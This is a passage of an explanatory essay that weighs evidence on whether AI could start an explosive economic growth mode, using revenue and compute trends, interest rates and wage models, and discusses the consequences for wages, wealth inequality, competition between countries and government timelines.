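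Computing capacity is growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

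Investment is growing more slowly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be about 37% more than in 2026.

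| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Latest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | 4 months (January to August 2026) | 9 months (since August 2026) |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | 2.3 months (second quarter of 2026) | 5.4 months (third quarter of 2026) |
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | 5 months (2023) | 9 months (since 2024) |
| Capital spending by the four companies | 14 months (year to third quarter of 2026) | 26 months (if it reaches $1 trillion in 2027) |

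Every measure in the table except capital spending is still doubling in less than a year, so AI is currently growing at least as fast as the sector in the example, though none of the measures is close to doubling in weeks.

### Why most fast-growing industries slow down

A few years of fast growth in one sector is weak evidence of a new growth mode. In its early years, a new mode would look like an ordinary industry with a successful new product, and there have been many such industries but at most a few changes of growth mode.

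Hanson's explanation is that the size of the whole economy eventually limits its fast-growing parts. AI investment shows how soon that can happen. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 0.6% of world output at market exchange rates, and the world invests roughly a quarter of its output. If their spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would absorb all the world's investment in six or seven years.

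Their own money is running short much earlier than that. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies had $62 billion in cash left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their businesses brought in. To keep spending at this pace, they need outside money or much higher revenue from AI.

Customers' budgets are a limit too. Meta and Microsoft have been among Anthropic's largest customers, but they now push their staff to use in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Other companies have started to cap what their engineers spend on AI.

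Growth in computing capacity is an especially unreliable sign, because prices can fall as fast as quantity rises. Computers' share of American business income began to shrink even as companies used far more computing power. A new growth mode has to take a growing share of output, so revenue is the better measure. But revenue can understate growth in use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the increase in Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, so customers' use of its models grew faster than its revenue.

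The surge of 2026 could be temporary, as You and Bye describe. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, but only threefold in 2024. Coding agents that became good enough in late 2025 set off a second surge, which may now be fading in the same way. Whether a third follows depends on what else AI learns to do, such as running large projects or handling most office work. If revenue has grown mainly because the models improved, it can keep growing as long as they do, but if it has grown mainly because more people adopted AI, growth should slow once most likely customers have it.

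Still, AI revenue has already grown faster than the usual precedents. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had gone from about $10 billion in yearly revenue to $100 billion as quickly as OpenAI planned to, in roughly three years. Anthropic's run rate then went from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. This growth is a good reason to think AI is not a typical software business, but AI is still a long way from being a new growth mode. Its revenue would have to grow at least another 60-fold to make up 10% of world output.

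You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They use this calculation, which isn't a forecast, to argue that within six years either AI's growth will have slowed or AI will have reshaped the economy. Each further year of tripling would therefore be real evidence for the second outcome. OpenAI's flat autumn is weak evidence for a slowdown.

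### Building data centres and using AI

World growth has not sped up. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). War in the Middle East and high oil prices have held growth down in 2026, while AI investment has supported it.

Growth in the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and the four big spenders, is not unusual either. The IMF forecasts 2.3% for both 2026 and 2027, slightly above the 2.1% it expects for advanced economies in 2026.

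Spending on data centres can raise these numbers even if nobody finds the data centres useful, because statisticians count construction and equipment as output when companies buy them. The four companies' quarterly spending rose by about $96 billion over the year, or $384 billion at an annual rate. World output at market exchange rates is roughly $120 trillion, so the increase directly accounts for around 0.3 percentage points of growth. This is an upper estimate, because some of the money went on higher prices and on things other than AI.

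Only the increase in spending counts towards growth. If the companies spent the same record amount next year, their contribution would drop to zero, and if they cut back it would turn negative. The IMF's forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

Much of the benefit also goes to other countries. When an American company buys servers from Taiwan, the purchase adds to American investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, and the output appears in Taiwan's accounts. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* reports that imports will offset the boost to the American economy, and that forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand have been raised because those countries supply the hardware.

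For AI to start a new growth mode, the people who use it would also have to produce more, which should appear as higher output per hour of work. The IMF thinks broad gains are possible, but writes that it "remains to be seen" whether AI demand will lead to faster productivity growth, as quoted in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*.

Any gains so far would be hard to detect. Customers pay less than $200 billion a year for generative AI. If it were worth twice that to them, the benefit would come to about 0.3% of world output, built up over several years. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of gradual automation, including the one in which growth eventually explodes, also predict slow growth now.

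Workers' share of income is also hard to interpret. We would expect it to fall if machines were taking over work, but high profits in an investment boom would have the same effect. And the share began falling before the AI boom. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American private business, it fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, and ChatGPT came out only in 2022.

### What interest rates and economists imply

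The interest rates that long-term lenders accept depend partly on the growth they expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people believed AI would soon make them much richer, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Real rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, since savings would be useless. When the economists first made this argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI capable of transforming the economy was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly wrong.

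The standard formula behind this reasoning is

real interest rate = *ρ* + *θ* × expected growth in consumption per person.

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

But uncertainty about future growth weakens the test considerably. Suppose growth has some chance of jumping from 2% to 30% a year after two decades and otherwise stays at 2%. With the same values of *ρ* and *θ*, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be as follows.

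| Chance of the jump | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

Even a 50% chance of explosive growth adds only about two percentage points to interest rates. A bond is worth most to people in the futures where they stay relatively poor, so those futures largely determine its price. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that lenders do not regard explosive growth as certain, but rates would be almost the same whether lenders saw a 10% chance of it or none.

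Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean more of the same goods or entirely new ones, and that the formula fits the first case better. If AI made it possible to buy many more years of healthy life, people might save more to afford them, and interest rates could fall. Workers who expected to lose their jobs might save more too. Fear of extinction might have little effect on saving, because people can plan only for the futures in which they survive.

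*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the effect. In its model, AI takes over labour income, and each household's share of the new AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete for wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. If households behave this way, low rates are even stronger evidence that they do not expect such AI soon.

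Bond yields have surged recently, according to Business Standard, but this doesn't clearly show that lenders have started to expect explosive growth from AI. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026, governments have large debts, and technology companies are competing for money to build data centres. Any of these could raise yields by itself.

Surveys of economists support the same conclusion as the bond market and have a similar weakness. In the survey Davidson cited, no expert gave more than a 10% chance that growth would average above 5% a year until 2100. If lenders agreed with them, the effect on interest rates would be too small to notice. The survey also took place before AI could write most of a company's software, so those economists were not judging the industry now in question.

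## What doublings in weeks or months would mean for wages, ownership and government

If world output doubled every two weeks, it would double 26 times in a year and become 67 million times as large, though limits on energy would probably end such growth within months. At slower rates, output would rise about 4,000-fold in a year if it doubled every month, and about 1,000-fold in a decade if it doubled every year. At today's 3% a year, a thousandfold rise takes more than two centuries.

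Economists have models of wages and profits in an economy where machines do the work, though in most of them output takes more than a year to double. Writing about the effects on governments and rivalry between countries is mostly conjecture.

### Wages while production still needs people

Automation can raise pay for work that machines cannot yet do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and output grows by 15% a year. Pay in jobs that AI does not affect directly, such as construction, ends up 34% higher than it would have been without AI. Pay in office and professional jobs ends up 11.5% lower, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed.

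In one scenario, which is given no probability, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is therefore almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital.

Automation can make wages collapse even before machines can do every task. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), people are well paid as long as they are scarcer in the tasks left to them than machines are in the automated ones. With the model's starting capital, this holds until machines can do about 82% of tasks. Beyond that, so many displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks that some have to compete with machines directly, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. Building more machines makes people relatively scarce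 again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which machines learn to do every task within twenty years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the twenty years are up, and output later grows by 18% a year. Based on their numbers, the final wage would be about 64% below the starting one. If a burst of automation leaves many harder tasks to people, wages collapse but start to recover after about nine years.

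Wages could fall, but how far they would fall is much less certain. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that the same data on today's economy are compatible with very different wages after full automation.

### Wages once machines can do everything

When a machine can do any job, an employer will pay a person no more than the machine would cost. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, measures that cost in computing power. An electrician would earn what the computing power needed to replace them could produce elsewhere.

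In this model, workers as a group never earn less than they did before the machines arrived, because they could always set up a separate economy without AI and produce as much as before. But their wages eventually stop rising while output keeps growing. Once machines have as much computing power as all human brains combined, labour's share of income is at most half. Ten doublings of computing power later, it is below 0.1%, even if nobody's wage has fallen. If computing power doubled every two weeks, those ten doublings would take twenty weeks.

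That is still some way off. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of 10^22 operations a second for all AI computing in 2025. At 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second per brain, the range Restrepo uses, eight billion people have 800 to 800,000 times as much computing power, so AI computing would have to double about 10 to 20 times to match them.

In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, once machines can do any job, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. The model also covers brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. A salary of $60,000 would shrink to less than $1,900 in ten years. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so each one produces and consumes less over time. This is a Malthusian economy in which the growing population consists of machines. Machines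 may cost less to sustain than people, so wages could fall below what people need to survive.

The two models disagree because they assume different things about what else is scarce. Doubling computing power and labour doubles output in Restrepo's model, while doubling every input in Hanson's raises output by only 71%, as if land or something else were in fixed supply. Restrepo accepts that the separate economy might not protect wages if its workers had to compete with machines for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. An economy that doubled in weeks would soon run short of such resources, so Hanson's assumption fits that case better.

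Trammell and Korinek also find that land affects wages even when landowners receive only a small share of income. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and land is fixed, wages stagnate when technology raises the productivity of people and machines equally, and fall when it raises only that of machines. Wages can fall even without a land constraint, because investors may build robots instead of the equipment that people use. If equipment accounts for a third of production in the jobs people do, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 29%, unless human work becomes more productive too.

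People might keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. In Hanson's model, if such jobs keep a fifth of labour's old weight in production, wages first drop to about a fifth of their old level, then rise with output and recover in five or six years. Restrepo doubts that customers would insist on a person at any price. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child much better medical care because it lacked a human touch. If enough computing can make up for the missing human touch, the wage still can't exceed the cost of that computing.

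Others dispute that machines would take over all the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that people could keep a share of income for a long time if physical tasks need far more computing than mental ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what machines produce, and that the cost of checking will limit growth. If either is right, wages would hold up better, but output would probably not double in weeks.

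### Income from capital and land

In Hanson's model, wages fall by 97% over ten years while output grows about 100-fold. People who own a constant fraction of the economy's capital therefore become very rich, and those who live on wages alone become very poor.

Wealth is distributed much less equally than income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

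The actual figure could be higher, because company shares would probably gain more than ordinary houses. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. According to the essay, the rich would also save more and get better returns, so the gap would keep widening. In the past, adding machines made workers scarcer and raised their pay, which limited this kind of inequality, but that would no longer happen with full automation.

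Landowners might eventually earn more than the owners of machines. If production cannot do without a resource in fixed supply, that resource will come to limit output, and its owners will eventually receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek consider such a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. But today's share is a poor guide to an economy that doubles every few weeks, since it could go through several centuries' worth of growth in five months.

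Redistribution would take only a small share of output. After ten yearly doublings, 1% of world output would be about ten times today's total. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) similarly argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a small fraction of output could then satisfy many competing values almost completely. But someone would still have to collect the money and decide to share it. Trammell's essay proposes a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would be global because owners could otherwise move their capital to wherever taxes were low.

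In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a world with many competing powers, cheap machine workers, little regulation and secure property rights. People without capital would depend on charity or redistribution. If digital minds were also entitled to payments from a common fund, and their number doubled every week while the fund doubled every two weeks, each payment would halve every two weeks. Requiring whoever creates a new mind to provide for it would avoid this.

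### Living standards after the two earlier revolutions

Farming let world population grow more than thirtyfold between 5000 BC and AD 1, apparently without making most people richer. Shorter skeletons from farming societies suggest that health may have worsened. Height reflects disease as well as food, so it does not measure income. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, also accepts that material living standards may have declined for much of history.

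For decades, ordinary workers in early industrial Britain gained little from rising output per person. Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages then began to rise along with productivity. Some other wage series start rising earlier, so it is uncertain how long wages stagnated. Fast population growth and a long war with France also held living standards down, so new machinery was not the only cause.

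Both cases show that output can grow for a long time without much benefit to most people. After farming spread, the gains went into feeding more people. In Britain they went largely to profits until wages caught up. Factories still needed workers, so workers could claim a share of the gains. That would not be true in an economy that needed no workers, so the eventual rise in British wages is weak evidence that wages would recover after full automation.

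Even if wages recovered, the delay could matter more. Forty years, about two generations, gave families time to move to new towns and learn new trades, but people would not learn faster just because output doubled every month.

### Countries and firms that grow at different speeds

Suppose two countries start out the same size and one grows 10% faster, doubling eleven times while the other doubles ten times. The faster country is then twice as large. This takes about 230 years if the slower country doubles every 23 years, which is roughly today's rate, ten years if it doubles every year, and twenty weeks if it doubles every two weeks. Governments now have generations to respond to a small difference in growth, but with two-week doublings they might have less than half a year.

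A head start would matter too. If two firms were the same size and one began doubling every two weeks three months before the other, it would be about 90 times as large by the time the second started. That ratio would hold for as long as both grew at the same rate.

When growth accelerates, a lead keeps widening. The hyperbolic economy from the start of this account begins at size 1 and would reach infinity after 200 years. A second economy that follows the same rule but starts 10% larger is 57% larger than the first after 150 years and eleven times as large after 180.

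Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, uses this logic to argue that the leading country in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. According to Forethought's summary, this would happen only if the country tried hard. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if rivals do not catch up by copying the leader's technology, buying its machines or using force. Nobody knows how rivals would respond, so a prediction that one country would dominate is conjecture.

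The economic argument is stronger for poor countries. Many have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell argues that this advantage disappears when machines replace workers, so countries' relative incomes would depend mainly on how much capital they started with. Countries with valuable land or energy could be exceptions.

### Laws and elections

Governments work to calendars that assume slow growth. If output doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold between two American presidential elections. A government that spent 35% of output at the start of a year and kept its budget fixed in dollars would be spending 17.5% by the end if output doubled once, and less than 0.01% if output doubled every month. Setting taxes and budgets as percentages of output would help, but officials would still have to measure output and collect the money on time.

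*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century's technological and political changes compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within a day would probably have been much riskier. The paper also describes the US review of a COVID vaccine, in which a key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If output doubled every two weeks, it would more than double during that notice period.

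AI advisers could help officials draft and check laws faster. But people would still need time to understand a proposal and agree on it, and international agreements often take years or decades. Bostrom and colleagues warn that governments might rush through bad rules, or that good rules might be out of date before they take effect. They also suggest that automated police and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without broad public support. This could happen at any rate of growth, but fast growth would leave the public less time to resist.

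Institutions might also slow the growth itself. Erdil and Besiroglu include regulation among nine arguments against explosive growth. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive, but leave open how strongly governments would regulate AI. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation could bring workers large gains, though the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output. Governments therefore have a reason to slow automation even if the technology is safe.

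Competition gives governments a reason not to slow growth. If one country alone slowed its growth slightly, its economy would be half the size of its rival's after ten doublings. At current growth rates, a country can keep strict rules for decades before it falls far behind. Faster growth would make any attempt to slow it depend more on an international agreement, while leaving countries less time to reach one.

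### Explosion and collapse

Roodman concludes that an economy that can grow explosively can also collapse. In his models, when every input both contributes to output and depends on it, inputs either grow towards infinity or decay towards zero. A steady state is possible in theory, but a small disturbance pushes the economy away from it.

Suppose an economy of size 1 gains 0.5% a year from investment and new ideas, and this percentage rises in proportion to the economy's size. It also loses 0.5% a year, whatever its size, as equipment wears out and people forget skills. At size 2 it gains 1% and loses 0.5%, so it grows. If a disaster cuts it to size 1, growth stops. If the disaster cuts it to 0.9, losses exceed gains, so it shrinks, which lowers the gains further. An economy that grew exponentially would return to its old growth rate after either shock.

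The isolated people of Tasmania and Flinders Island, whom Kremer studied, may be real cases of such a decline. The modern world economy is far larger, so an ordinary recession would not push it into one.

A fast-growing economy could also destroy something it depends on. In Roodman's simulation with natural resources, plentiful resources make growth explode about a thousand years earlier, but the economy collapses as they are depleted. However, the simulation assumes that each unit of output does a fixed amount of damage and that people never switch to cleaner methods. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic and treats it as evidence of a tendency rather than a forecast.

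Jones argues that the weak links that delay the benefits of AI could also make its dangers arrive sooner, because damage to one essential part of an economy can stop the rest. An attacker could use AI to disable the financial system even if machines could not yet run hospitals or build houses. The resulting collapse could happen long before output doubled in weeks, or even if such growth never started.
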